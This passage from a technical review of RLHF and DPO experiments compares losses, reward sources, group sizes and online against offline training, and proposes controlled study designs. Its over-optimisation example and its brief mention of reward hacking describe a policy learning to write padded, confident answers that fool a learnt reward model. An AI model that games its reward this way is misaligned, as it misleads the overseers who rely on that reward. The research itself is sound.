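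In experiments, the benefit of using more answers tends to level off at around eight. *Contrastive Reinforced Policy Optimization via Privileged Self-Distillation* (2026) tested a related method on search tasks with an 8B model, and accuracy rose from 24.8% with one answer to 32.4% with four, 34.2% with eight and 34.9% with sixteen. The paper attributes the differences solely to the quality of the training signal because all runs had the same number of steps, but the sixteen-answer run also used 16 times as many answers as the one-answer run. On coding tasks, *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) reports final GRPO accuracies of 15.6%, 15.3% and 15.4% with 8, 12 and 16 answers. Because this comparison starts at eight, it can't show whether two or four answers would have been enough.

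*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that GRPO's objective fluctuated less with groups of eight than with groups of two on a 1.5B model, but a smoother training curve is not evidence of a better model. The variance formula predicts smaller fluctuations with larger groups when the number of prompts is fixed, but a developer could instead reduce noise by using more prompts.

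At a 5% success rate, two answers to each of eight prompts yield an average of 0.76 groups with both right and wrong answers, while 16 answers to one prompt yield 0.56. By that count, small groups do no worse even on hard prompts when the total number of answers is fixed, although a larger group with both kinds of answer contains more contrasts between them. Varying the group size by prompt may work better. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) gives the example of an easier question with a right answer on the second attempt and a harder one with its first on the tenth. With eight attempts at each, several on the easier question would be wasted and the model would learn nothing from the harder one. An experiment on K should report results by prompt difficulty, because an average over all prompts can hide a benefit on the hard ones.

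### An experiment that isolates K

To change only K, an experimenter can sample and score the same eight candidates for each prompt in every arm, then compute the loss on a random subset of K. With All-Pairs or leave-one-out squares, the expected update at any given policy is then the same in every arm.

| Arm | N | K | Prompts | Responses in the loss | Prompts per batch | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
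| A | 8 | 2 | 30,000 | 60,000 | 256 | 117 |
| B | 8 | 4 | 30,000 | 120,000 | 256 | 117 |
| C | 8 | 8 | 30,000 | 240,000 | 256 | 117 |
| D | 8 | 2 | 60,000 | 120,000 | 512 | 117 |

Arms A, B and C measure the effect of K on a fixed set of prompts. Arms B and D use the same number of responses in the loss, in total and per step, so comparing them shows whether it is better to train on more responses per prompt or more prompts. Arm D still needs twice as many sampled candidates as arm B, which a study of total compute would have to count. Each arm also needs its own learning-rate search, because a less noisy gradient may allow larger steps.

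The subset should be random because always including the best answer would change the average reward along with K. With normally distributed rewards, the best of eight answers and one random other average 0.61 standard deviations above the mean, the best and three random others average 0.20, and all eight average zero. A developer who intends to use the best answer can run that version too, but the result will combine the effects of K and selection.

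Online training can also separate the number of answers generated from the number used for updates. *Not All Rollouts are Useful* (2025) generates a large group of answers and updates only on the subset with the greatest spread of rewards. This reached 99% of standard GRPO's peak performance 1.7 to 3 times faster. An additional arm with a random subset of the same size would show how much of the speedup comes from a smaller K and how much from picking informative answers.

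## Changing only the source of the reward

The reward sources of two pipelines can differ in several ways at once. Moving from InstructGPT's pipeline to Zephyr's, for example, changes the judge from people to GPT-4, replaces scores in the loss with labels, and removes the separate reward model. The table splits the reward source into four questions and gives a pair of arms that would test each one.

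| Question | Arms that differ only on this point |
|---|---|
| Who judges? | People's labels and an AI judge's labels on the same pairs |
| Does the loss use a label or a score? | "A is better" and "A is better by 0.6", from the same judge |
| How accurate is the reward model? | The known judge and a learnt copy of it |
| Is the reward implicit or explicit? | The implicit reward of a DPO model and a separate reward model, both trained on the same labels |

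### A label or a score

NVIDIA's offline comparison of DPO with backward-KL RPO also tests labels against scores, because both methods used the same judge's preference pairs but only RPO used the size of the reward gap. Using the scores brought no clear benefit, but the test is weak because the two losses are nearly the same when eta is large.

The DPO arm also benefited indirectly from the judge's scores, because Sun and colleagues used them to pick the best of several answers as the preferred response. A stricter test would pair two random answers and give one arm only the label and the other the gap between their scores.

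Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, tested losses that use both. Their main loss, RDPO, starts from the KL-regularised objective and adds the known rating to the unknown reward. The policy's implicit reward then has to account for both parts. Subtracting the rating part leaves the part that has to explain the label:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RDPO}} = -\log\sigma(g - t), \qquad t = \frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\big[\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big]$$

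Here $g$ is the implicit gap, $\hat r$ is the rating, and $\beta_1$ sets how much the ratings affect the loss. A very large $\beta_1$ makes $t$ zero and gives ordinary DPO. The table shows the gradient with respect to $g$ at the first step, where $g$ is zero.

| Scaled rating gap, t | DPO | Backward-KL RPO | RDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 1 | −0.50 | −0.23 | −0.73 |
| 2 | −0.50 | −0.38 | −0.88 |
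| 4 | −0.50 | −0.48 | −0.98 |

When two answers have the same rating, RPO does not train the model to prefer either one, while RDPO trains on the pair's preference label as strongly as DPO does. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Data Is the Algorithm* that GPT-4 sometimes gave both answers in an UltraFeedback pair the same score, and that the choice of the preferred one was then arbitrary. RDPO therefore learns arbitrary preferences from those pairs.

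Viano and colleagues trained three SFT models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the trained models' answers with GPT-4's on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. RDPO had the highest win rate in three of the six combinations of model and benchmark, and came second or third in the others. A second new loss, ML-RDPO, came first in two, and RPO in one. DPO, IPO and SimPO, which use only labels, never had the highest win rate, and neither did Distill DPO, which uses only scores.

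The losses were not tuned equally. Viano and colleagues tried five values of the extra setting in each of their main losses on one model, then used the best value for the other two models. Most losses used a beta of 0.1 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, but Distill DPO and IPO used a learning rate of 10⁻⁷. Choosing the best of five values can produce a small lead by luck, and the different learning rates make the score-only comparison hard to interpret.

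The ML-RDPO result is weaker evidence for combining labels with scores than it looks. This loss adds the DPO loss to a squared error on the rating gap:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ML-RDPO}} = -\log\sigma(g) + \frac{(\Delta_{\hat r} - g)^2}{2V}$$

where $\Delta_{\hat r}$ is the unscaled rating gap and $V$ is the assumed variance of its error. Setting the gradient to zero gives $g = \Delta_{\hat r} + V\sigma(-g)$. With the selected $V$ of 0.01, the label moves the best implicit gap by less than 0.01. ML-RDPO is then almost the same loss as Distill DPO, so the label probably can't explain a difference between them. The learning rate might.

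RDPO's lead over DPO has two possible causes. The loss requires a wider gap for pairs whose ratings differ more, but the ratings also widen the required gap on average, which a constant margin would do without any ratings. An experimenter can separate these effects by shuffling the rating gaps across pairs, which keeps the same distribution of margins but removes the information about individual pairs.

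A robustness test in the same paper comes close to this control. Viano and colleagues swapped the ratings of the preferred and rejected answers in up to 30% of the pairs. Performance fell quickly with a $\beta_1$ of 1/40, which gives the ratings heavy weight, but hardly changed with the selected value of 1/10. They conclude that a well-chosen $\beta_1$ makes RDPO robust. But the small change may also mean that the correct ratings contributed little at that setting, which shuffling all of them would confirm or rule out.

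In theory, scores should help most when the rewards are far apart. If the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, the worse answer wins 0.67% of comparisons when the reward gap is 5 and 0.25% when it is 6. Using labels to tell these gaps apart takes thousands of comparisons, while accurate scores show the difference immediately. The theory in Viano and colleagues' paper reflects this. They cite an earlier bound for DPO in which the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, and prove a bound for ML-RDPO that grows only polynomially if the rating errors are small and normally distributed.

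These are upper bounds, so they don't show that DPO does this badly on real data. The difference between gaps of 5 and 6 affects how far the policy should move, but hardly affects the choice of answer, because the same answer is better in both cases.

Scores still leave some ambiguity because all three of Viano and colleagues' losses use only the gap between the two ratings. Ratings of 9 and 7 therefore have the same effect as ratings of 3 and 1, although a model should arguably imitate both answers in the first pair and neither in the second. The paper leaves the design of a loss that uses the individual ratings for future work.

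### The known judge and a learnt copy

Developers who rely on human judgements can't ask people to score every new answer during online training, so they have to train a reward model on a finite set of human choices. Sun and colleagues simulated this by training reward models on their stored preferences and repeating the online runs with these models in place of the known judge. The known judge still did the final scoring. Each win-rate cell shows the result with the known judge, then with the learnt reward model. The last column compares the two gains in average reward over the SFT model.

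| Model and loss | Win rate, lmsys test | Win rate, AlpacaEval | Share of the reward gain that remained, lmsys test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, backward KL | 78.6% → 57.3% | 77.9% → 58.5% | 19% |
| 8B, RLOO | 77.9% → 57.3% | 74.8% → 56.7% | 15% |
| 70B, backward KL | 85.7% → 52.9% | 85.5% → 52.2% | 8% |
| 70B, RLOO | 78.5% → 52.6% | 76.1% → 53.8% | 5% |

The reward source mattered far more than the loss, and it also affected how much the choice of loss mattered. On the 70B lmsys test, backward KL beat RLOO by 7.2 points with the known judge but by only 0.3 points with the learnt model. A team that compared these two losses using only a poor reward model would probably have concluded that they were equivalent.

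Even the small remaining gains are somewhat overstated, because Sun and colleagues chose each run's best checkpoint by the known judge's reward on validation prompts. In their training curves, the learnt reward keeps rising while the judge's reward falls, which is the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues studied. A developer who watched only the learnt reward would have kept training and ended up with a worse model.

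One formula explains both curves. Let $r$ be the judge's reward and $\hat r$ the learnt one. The optimal policy for the learnt reward weights the SFT model's answers by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$. As beta falls, $1/\beta$ rises, and the average rewards for a prompt change at these rates:

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[\hat r]}{d(1/\beta)} = \mathrm{Var}_\pi(\hat r), \qquad \frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{d(1/\beta)} = \mathrm{Cov}_\pi(r, \hat r)$$

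The learnt reward cannot fall, because a variance is never negative. The judge's reward rises as long as the covariance is positive, meaning that answers with a higher learnt reward also tend to score higher with the judge. Both the variance and the covariance are computed over the policy's current answers, so the covariance can turn negative as those answers change.

Suppose 70% of the SFT model's answers to a prompt are ordinary, 29.9% are good, and 0.1% are padded and full of confident phrases. The learnt reward model correctly scores the ordinary answers 0 and the good ones 1. The judge scores the padded answers −1, but the learnt model, which was trained on very few of them, scores them 3.

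| Policy | Padded answers | Average learnt reward | Average judge's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.1% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Beta of 1 | 1.3% | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Beta of 0.5 | 12% | 1.03 | 0.55 |
| Beta of 0.33 | 55% | 2.05 | −0.14 |
| Beta of 0.25 | 91% | 2.81 | −0.81 |

Training improves the policy at first, because it mostly shifts probability from ordinary answers to good ones. Padded answers then come to dominate the policy's output. Gradient training doesn't follow exactly this sequence of policies, but it moves in the same general direction. A test on pairs from the SFT model would not have revealed the problem, because only about 0.2% of those pairs contain a padded answer.

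Random errors would have a milder effect. If the judge's rewards and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the covariance stays constant and the judge's reward keeps rising, but the policy drifts further for each unit of gain. The fall in NVIDIA's curves therefore suggests that the learnt models made systematic errors on the kinds of answer the policies learnt to write.

The two learnt reward models were trained differently, so the larger drop at 70B does not show that learnt rewards work worse for large policies. Both models started from the SFT checkpoint and made one pass over the preference data at a constant learning rate. The 8B model used the Bradley–Terry loss, a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and batches of 512, which gives about 234 steps. The 70B model used a regression loss, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and batches of 256, which gives about 469 steps. Regression needs numerical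 targets, presumably the judge's scores, so the 70B model may have been trained on richer information and still helped less.

Sun and colleagues do not report either reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs, and they treat how to train a good one as outside the paper's scope. Their conclusion is suitably narrow: simply training a reward model on the preference dataset is probably not enough.

Learnt reward models have worked in other pipelines. In AlpacaFarm, PPO with a reward model learnt from human labels clearly improved on its starting model. Ivison and colleagues' PPO runs also used learnt reward models and slightly outperformed DPO. NVIDIA's result is best read as a warning about one simple recipe. Varying the number of preferences, with the same reward-model loss at each size, would show how much of the lost gain better training could recover.

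### When a more accurate reward model does not help

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy, the share of test pairs in which it gives the better answer the higher score. *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a case in which scores from the less accurate model produced the better policy. It compared two ways of scoring four stored answers to each prompt. One used a 27B Skywork reward model, which outputs a single number and achieved 94.3 on RewardBench. The other used the 70B Llama 3.1 chat model, which was prompted to write a score from 0 to 9 and achieved 84.0 on the same benchmark.

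They built preference pairs from each set of scores and ran DPO from the same 8B SFT model. The Llama-labelled pairs gave better results on every benchmark, by an average of 1.4 points. He and colleagues suggest that RewardBench undervalues models that write their scores as text, and that such models judge overall quality better.

Several other differences could explain the result. The Llama model is more than twice as large and is from the same family as the policy's base network. The scores also determined which answers went into the pairs. A ten-value scale produces many ties and a continuous score almost none, so the two arms probably trained on different pairs as well as different labels. Having both models label one fixed set of pairs would remove that confound.

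For methods that use the scores themselves, the spread of the scores matters as well as the reward model's accuracy, which depends only on their order. A reward model that scores four answers 0.53, 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50 can be perfectly accurate, but it changes the policy much less than one that scores them 3, 1, −1 and −3.

The covariance formula shows when this makes a difference. Suppose the judge's rewards for a prompt have a standard deviation of 1. Reward model P has a correlation of 0.9 with the judge and a standard deviation of 0.2, while reward model Q has a correlation of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 1. Each model's covariance with the judge is the correlation times both standard deviations, which gives 0.18 for P and 0.60 for Q. At the same large beta, training with Q therefore raises the judge's reward more than three times as much.

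This advantage disappears at equal KL divergence. If the rewards are normally distributed, the gain in the judge's reward is

$$\Delta = \rho\, s\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation and $s$ is the standard deviation of the judge's rewards. The spread of the learnt rewards has dropped out, and P now gains 50% more than Q. An experiment that compares reward models at a single beta can therefore rank them in the wrong order, and each model needs its own search.

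Changing beta can't correct for a spread in reward scores that varies between prompts. If a reward model gives nearly identical scores to all of the policy's answers on medical questions but not on cooking questions, the policy will learn mostly from the cooking questions. Anyone comparing reward models should therefore report the standard deviation of the scores within each prompt along with their accuracy, both measured on the policy's own answers.

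None of this explains He and colleagues' result, because ordinary DPO doesn't use the size of the scores. The spread of scores could affect their experiment only through ties and the choice of pairs.

### Implicit and explicit rewards

Any DPO model can also serve as a reward model, because its implicit reward scores every possible answer. If an implicit and an explicit reward model both fitted a judge's preferences perfectly, they would agree on every reward gap. With limited data they can agree on the training pairs and still differ on new answers, so comparing them tests how well each generalises.

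Lin and colleagues (2024) compared implicit and explicit reward models on data unlike the training set. The implicit models usually generalised worse, according to Sun and colleagues' summary of the result.

The formula for the implicit reward suggests a reason. The reward is a sum over the tokens of an answer:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \beta\sum_{i}\log\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

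Here $y_i$ is the $i$-th token and $y_{<i}$ are the tokens before it. The score therefore depends on how much training has raised the probability of particular wordings, so a correct answer in unfamiliar words may get a low score. Small effects of style also add up across tokens. If training has raised the log-probability of a chatty style by 0.05 per token, a 200-token answer in that style gains 10 in total. With a beta of 0.1, this adds 1 to the implicit reward, enough to win 73% of comparisons against an equally good answer in another style.

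An explicit reward model usually takes the whole answer as input and computes one score from its final internal state. It can learn that two wordings mean the same thing without becoming more likely to generate either. It can still learn a preference for style or length, as the over-optimised models above show, so the difference is one of degree.

In NVIDIA's experiments at 8B, DPO on the stored preferences reached a win rate of 70.5%, while online training with an explicit reward model learnt from the same preferences reached about 57%. This comparison changes more than the kind of reward, because the explicit reward model had to score answers from a changing policy, while DPO trained only on stored ones. The result therefore does not necessarily contradict Lin and colleagues.

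*Explicit Preference Optimization* raises a different objection to DPO, about prompts that the reference policy already handles well. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 73% of the time, and the reference policy already gives A 73% of the time and B 27%. If the goal is to match the distribution of human preferences, training should leave these probabilities unchanged. But DPO with a beta of 1 fits an implicit reward gap of 1, which multiplies the odds of A by $e$ and raises its probability to 88%.

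The paper proves a general version of this for DPO, IPO and a broad class of similar losses. Under mild assumptions, training that moves the policy closer to the ideal on prompts where the reference policy is poor must also move the policy away from the ideal on prompts where the reference policy is already perfect. These losses pull the policy towards the reference equally strongly on every prompt, and they always fall when the policy moves away from the reference in the direction of the preferences.

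A related complaint in the paper is that beta should give the reference policy at one end of its range and the ideal policy at the other, but does not. As beta approaches zero, the optimum of the KL-regularised objective puts all its probability on the single best answer and loses the ideal policy's variety.

Both objections also apply to an explicit reward model. If such a model learns the correct reward gap of 1, the KL-regularised objective with a beta of 1 also raises A to 88%. This is an error if the policy should mirror the range of human tastes, but it is the intended result if the developer wants higher average reward. Like DPO, the paper's alternative losses do not use a separate reward model. "Explicit" in the title refers to penalties written directly into its losses, so comparing them with DPO would not test explicit reward models.

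### Who judges, and how

Changing a judge's instructions can matter more than changing the judge. He and colleagues had one Llama 70B model label answers in six ways, keeping the prompts and the number of pairs the same in every arm. After DPO, they averaged each resulting model's scores over five benchmarks.

| Instructions to the judge | Average score |
|---|---|
| No preference training (SFT model) | 34.03 |
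| Score one answer at a time | 43.45 |
| Compare two answers | 41.47 |
| Compare, with an explanation | 41.75 |
| Compare, with general guidelines | 41.30 |
| Compare, with guidelines and an explanation | 41.23 |
| Compare, with detailed guidelines for the task and an explanation | 40.33 |

The simplest instructions gave the best result, 3.1 points above the most detailed ones. This difference is more than double the 1.4-point gap between Llama and Skywork as annotators. He and colleagues suspect that presenting two answers at once overloads the judge and that checklists narrow its judgement. The five comparison arms lie within 1.5 points of each other, so their order is less certain than the lead of single-answer scoring.

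He and colleagues also tried to make the scores more reliable. Compared with taking the model's single most likely score, averaging five sampled scores lowered the final result by 1.9 points, and weighting each possible score by its probability lowered it by 1.4. They suggest that random sampling added noise to the averages, and that artefacts of tokenisation (the splitting of text into units) distorted the weighted scores. Ties could also explain both results. Whole-number scores leave many answers tied, and if tied answers never form pairs, only pairs with a clearer difference remain. Finer scores would break those ties and let nearly equal answers into the training data.

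When the team added their recommendations one at a time, better annotation contributed 1.8 of the total gain of 5.3 points, better selection of response pairs 2.5, and better selection of prompts 1.1. Annotation is therefore only one part of data quality, and an experiment that improves annotation and pair selection together doesn't show which one helped.

Djuhera and colleagues checked the labels in five public datasets with a separate 8B reward model, FsfairX. It agreed with only 70% to 80% of the labels in four of them and with more in the fifth, a code dataset in which the worse answer often had a deliberate bug. The four include UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 scored, and HelpSteer, which people rated, so neither kind of judge clearly agreed more with the reward model.

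Djuhera and colleagues treat the disagreements as faults in the datasets. Some disagreements are probably due to faults in the reward model, and others may be near-ties with no right answer. FsfairX was also not fully independent, because its training data included UltraFeedback.

They then used HelpSteer3, a newer dataset of human preferences, to test whether the disputed labels do harm. Removing the pairs on which FsfairX disagreed with people raised the average benchmark score after DPO by 0.7 points for an 8B Llama model and 0.4 for a 7B Qwen model. A second filter, which kept only pairs with a reward gap above the 60th percentile, lowered the scores by 1.1 and 0.7 points.

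The first result is mild evidence that the disputed labels were unhelpful. It does not show that the reward model was right about them, because removing near-ties could have the same effect. Keeping every pair and flipping the disputed labels would test directly whether the reward model was right. The second filter kept about 40% of the pairs, so its poor result may come from having less data. Training on a random subset of the same size would control for this.

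### Human labels against AI labels

In comparisons of whole datasets, those with AI labels have tended to do better. According to Djuhera and colleagues, Ivison and colleagues concluded that synthetic datasets work better than human-annotated ones. In Djuhera and colleagues' own benchmark, the AI-labelled UltraFeedback raised the average score of their Llama model by 1.3 points over the SFT model, while the human-labelled HelpSteer raised it by 0.35. For Qwen, the gains were 1.8 and 0.5 points.

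UltraFeedback, however, has more than 60,000 prompts and HelpSteer about 10,700. The datasets also differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the answers. An AI judge rated over a third of HelpSteer's prompts as average quality or worse. These results help in choosing a dataset, but they provide very little evidence about whether GPT-4 or a person should label a given pair.

AlpacaFarm provides a better controlled comparison, and its results favour human labels. When people judged the models, PPO trained on human labels won 55% of its comparisons and PPO trained on simulated labels won 43%. This 12-point difference is not a reliable estimate of the general advantage of human labels, because the simulation deliberately flipped a quarter of its labels at random, human evaluators probably share tastes with human labellers, and the AI annotators date from 2023.

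Overlap between labeller and evaluator is hard to avoid in such a study, because an AI evaluator favours the model trained on AI labels, and human evaluators favour the model trained on human labels. Having both kinds of evaluator grade the same outputs gives four results instead of two. If the model trained on human labels wins by 6 points with human evaluators but loses by 6 points with the AI evaluator, each model has learned the preferences of its own label source. The evidence for a source is much stronger if its model wins with both kinds of evaluator.

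### Relabelling one fixed set of responses

An experimenter can study all four questions with one collection of stored answers. The SFT model writes two answers to each of 60,000 prompts, and no judge affects which answers are paired. The known judge labels the first 30,000 pairs, which are used only to train an explicit reward model and a DPO model whose implicit reward serves as a judge. Every source then labels the second 30,000 pairs, and each arm trains a fresh copy of the SFT model on those pairs.

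| Arm | Source of the labels | Rating gaps in the loss | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | People | None | DPO |
| B | AI judge | None | DPO |
| C | Known judge | None | DPO |
| D | Known judge | Correct gaps | RDPO |
| E | Known judge | The same gaps, shuffled between pairs | RDPO |
| F | Explicit reward model | None | DPO |
| G | Implicit reward of the DPO model | None | DPO |
| H | Known judge, with random flips at arm F's error rate | None | DPO |

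Comparing A with B shows how the choice of judge affects the results, and requires both human and AI evaluators. The known judge can score the other arms. Comparing D with E, with the average margin held fixed, tests whether the size of a rating gap is informative. Comparing C with F measures how much is lost by replacing the judge with a learnt copy, and comparing F with G shows the difference between explicit and implicit rewards.

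Arm H is included because two sets of labels with the same accuracy can have different effects. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many similar pairs, but a reward model that favours long answers makes the same mistake every time, and the policy can learn that mistake. If arm F does worse than arm H, the pattern of the errors matters as well as their number.

All arms use the same stored answers in the same order. Each arm needs its own search over beta and the learning rate, since noisy labels may require keeping the model closer to the reference policy. An AI judge that compares answers should also be given each pair with the answers in both orders, because some judges favour whichever answer comes first.

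The differences may be small. If people and the AI judge agree on 75% of the pairs, arms A and B have different labels on only 7,500 of the 30,000. The experimenter should publish the agreement rate, and could repeat the comparison on a set with a larger share of disputed pairs. This would make a difference easier to detect but would overstate the effect of changing the judge on an ordinary dataset.

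## Separating the reward source from where the responses come from

Relabelling a fixed set of responses changes only the reward source. An experimenter also has to decide whether to train on stored responses or newly generated ones. Comparisons of DPO with PPO or RLOO rarely isolate that choice, because they usually change the loss, the reward source and the origin of the responses together. Adding two intermediate arms between DPO and RLOO lets the experimenter change one of these at a time.

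| Arm | Loss | Source of the judgement | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | DPO | Labels in the dataset | Stored |
| Relabelled DPO | DPO | Learnt reward model | Stored |
| Online DPO | DPO | Learnt reward model | Fresh |
| RLOO | Leave-one-out squares | Learnt reward model | Fresh |

### Three cells out of four

With the loss held fixed, the reward source and the origin of the responses form a grid of two by two. Sun and colleagues filled three of its cells for each loss and model size, with four responses per prompt throughout. These are the win rates over the SFT model on AlpacaEval prompts:

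| Model and loss | Known judge, offline | Known judge, online | Learnt reward model, offline | Learnt reward model, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, backward KL | 72.3% | 77.9% | Not run | 58.5% |
| 8B, leave-one-out squares | 63.8% | 74.8% | Not run | 56.7% |
| 70B, backward KL | 81.0% | 85.5% | Not run | 52.2% |
| 70B, leave-one-out squares | 73.4% | 76.1% | Not run | 53.8% |

The experiment has no arm that trains on stored responses scored by the learnt reward model, so the poor results in the last column have two possible explanations. The reward model may score even the SFT model's answers inaccurately, or it may score those well and fail only when online training pushes the policy towards answers unlike any in the reward model's training data.

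For the 70B model with backward KL, offline training with the known judge scored 81.0% and online training with the learnt reward model scored 52.2%, a gap of 28.8 points. The missing arm is offline training with the learnt model. If it scored about 80%, the learnt model would be a good substitute for the judge on stored answers, and nearly all of the drop would come from using it online. If it scored about 53%, the learnt model would be too poor to train on even with stored answers. A developer with a bad reward model needs better preference data or better reward-model training, while one with a good reward model that fails online could train offline, stop earlier, or collect new preferences as the policy changes.

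The stored responses in this arm should be ones the reward model was not trained on. Sun and colleagues trained it on the same preference dataset that the offline arms used, so it may partly reproduce judge labels it has memorised from that dataset. They also collected 150,000 further prompts, and responses to those would be suitable. The known judge would then have to score the same new responses for a matching offline arm, and each reward source would need its own tuning.

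Best-of-n sampling can test the learnt reward model without a training run. The experimenter samples 16 answers to each prompt from the SFT model, selects the one the reward model scores highest, and scores it with the known judge. If the selected answers score hardly better than average, the reward model performs poorly on the SFT model's own answers.

### The online gain with a known judge

With the known judge, online training did better in all four settings. On AlpacaEval, the gain ranged from 2.7 to 11 points, and was 4.5 points for backward KL at 70B. On the lmsys test prompts, the same two 70B arms differed by 8.6 points.

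The arms also differed in the amount of training. The 70B online runs used batches of 64 prompts for at most 250 steps, for a total of at most 16,000 prompts, or 13% of one pass over the data. The offline runs made a full pass in batches of 256. The online policy trained on at most 64,000 scored answers, compared with 480,000 for the offline policy, and took about half as many steps.

Most of this favours the offline arm, so the online lead can't come from more data or more judge scores. The online scores covered different answers, those the policy was producing at the time. The effect of batch size is harder to predict, because small batches give noisier updates but allow more updates per prompt. An offline run on 16,000 prompts, with batches of 64 and 250 steps, would remove both differences.

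Tuning is a bigger concern at 8B, where Sun and colleagues searched over learning rates online but used a fixed one offline. They also tried betas down to 0.0001 online, far below the range of the offline search for the squared loss. The largest gain in the table, 11 points for the squared loss at 8B, may partly come from the wider online search. Tuning is less of a concern in the 70B comparison with backward KL, because both arms used the same learning rate and the offline search covered the whole range of eta-to-beta ratios searched online.

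### Repeating the process

Offline training can also use fresher responses if the developer periodically pauses to collect new ones. Sun and colleagues ran three such iterations with the 70B model and backward KL. Each iteration started from the policy the previous one had produced and used it as the new reference. The offline arm sampled a new dataset from that policy and had the known judge score the answers. The online arm only had to update its reference, since it already samples during training.

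| Iteration | Win rate, lmsys test, offline → online | Win rate, AlpacaEval, offline → online | Online lead in reward, lmsys test | Online lead in reward, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.9% → 85.7% | 79.3% → 85.5% | 0.163 | 0.098 |
| 2 | 85.2% → 88.3% | 88.1% → 88.0% | 0.111 | 0.080 |
| 3 | 90.3% → 90.1% | 92.2% → 93.8% | 0.075 | 0.106 |

Sun and colleagues observe that the gap shrinks with more iterations. On the lmsys prompts, it clearly shrinks in both win rate and average reward. On AlpacaEval, the lead in win rate fell from 6.2 points to 1.6, but the lead in average reward was as large at the end as at the start. Average reward is the better guide on AlpacaEval, because win rates above 90% leave little room for a difference between the arms. All of these figures come from single runs.

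Two offline iterations did about as well as one online run. At 8B, three iterations of offline DPO reached 83.0% on the test prompts, compared with 78.6% for a single online run with backward KL. Offline iterations are also more efficient per answer, because a developer can generate a whole dataset in parallel instead of waiting for new answers at every step.

Iteration changes more than the freshness of the responses, however. The optimal policy after one round is the reference policy reweighted by $e^{\eta r/\beta}$. When that policy becomes the next reference, a second round multiplies by the same factor again, so after $n$ rounds

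$$\pi_n(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, e^{n\eta r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This is also the optimum of a single round with beta divided by $n$. In the bread example with beta and eta at 1, the probability of answer A would rise from 40% to 64%, 83% and then 93% over three rounds. Some of the gain from iterating may therefore come from letting the model drift further from the SFT model. Sun and colleagues argue that iterating differs from lowering beta in practice because the developer can check the quality of each new reference, which makes reward hacking less likely. To isolate the effect of fresh responses, an experimenter could refresh them each round but keep the SFT model as the reference, with beta at a third of its original value.

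### Earlier comparisons of DPO and PPO

When Ivison and colleagues compared DPO with PPO, the two methods differed in reward source, in where the responses came from, and in loss. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average, but the gap was larger on some skills. It was 2.9 points ahead on coding and 2.3 on safety, but 2.5 behind on truthfulness.

They went on to rank four parts of the pipeline by importance: preference data first, then the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts used for policy training. The order partly reflects how many alternatives they tried, because they tested 14 preference datasets but only two algorithms, and the best and worst of 14 options will usually differ more than two options do. The ranking also depends on the goal. Adding mathematics and coding prompts slightly lowered the overall average with every reward model, but when PPO used a 70B reward model and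 prompts from the training set of GSM8k, a school mathematics benchmark, accuracy on that benchmark rose from 46% to 62%.

Their reward-model experiment bears on the missing arm. When a reward model picked the best of 16 answers from the SFT model, the 70B version raised scores by 10.3 points and the 13B version by 5.8. After PPO, the policy trained with the 70B model averaged 62.8 and the one trained with the 13B model averaged 62.2. The two tests used different sets of benchmarks, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the 70B model's advantage was large when picking from the SFT model's answers and small after online training, so a good best-of-n result doesn't guarantee a good online run.

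Xu and colleagues included iterative DPO as an intermediate condition between DPO and PPO. It repeatedly samples answers from the model, labels them with a learnt reward model and trains on them. On Anthropic's dialogue dataset, DPO scored 0.611, iterative DPO 0.678 and PPO 0.718 under a separate reward model. By this measure, self-generated answers with learnt labels closed more than half of the gap between DPO and PPO without changing the loss. The difference was smaller in GPT-4's evaluations, where the three methods won 53%, 54% and 58% of comparisons with the SFT model.

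The first round of their safety experiment is close to the arm that Sun and colleagues left out, because the answers came from the SFT model and the labels from a learnt reward model. The safety rate was 86.7%, compared with 71.8% for ordinary DPO from the same starting model, but the helpfulness score was lower, at −3.22 compared with −1.62. The learnt labels were evidently good enough to train a safer model. But the answers changed along with the labels, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

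On programming problems, where test cases served as an almost perfect known judge, PPO still did better than iterative DPO. With a 34B model on introductory problems from the APPS benchmark, the SFT model solved 38.6%, iterative DPO 34.2% and PPO 44.4%. PPO's lead depended heavily on its implementation. A basic version with batches of 64 solved only 18.0%. Normalising the advantages (PPO's estimates of how much better than expected each action was) raised this to 38.1%, larger batches to 42.3%, and a slowly updated reference policy to 44.4%. Iterative DPO was also at a disadvantage on hard problems. When none of the model's five attempts passed the tests, it used a solution from the dataset as the preferred answer, so half of the pair did not come from the model.

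Training only on other people's programs went much worse. On the CodeContests benchmark, offline DPO used correct and incorrect programs from the dataset. After one pass, the model wrote meaningless fragments and solved no problems, whereas the SFT model had solved 15.2%.

### Testing the explanations one at a time

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, from Google DeepMind, compares offline and online training with the same IPO loss. The team relabelled four public datasets with an 11B golden preference model. For the offline arm, they trained a 770M policy directly on those labels. For the online arm, they trained a 770M proxy preference model on the same labels, then used it to judge fresh pairs. They pooled many settings for the offline arm but used one fixed setting online, which should have favoured offline training. Online training still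 gave a higher win rate at most levels of KL divergence, and a higher peak on all four datasets.

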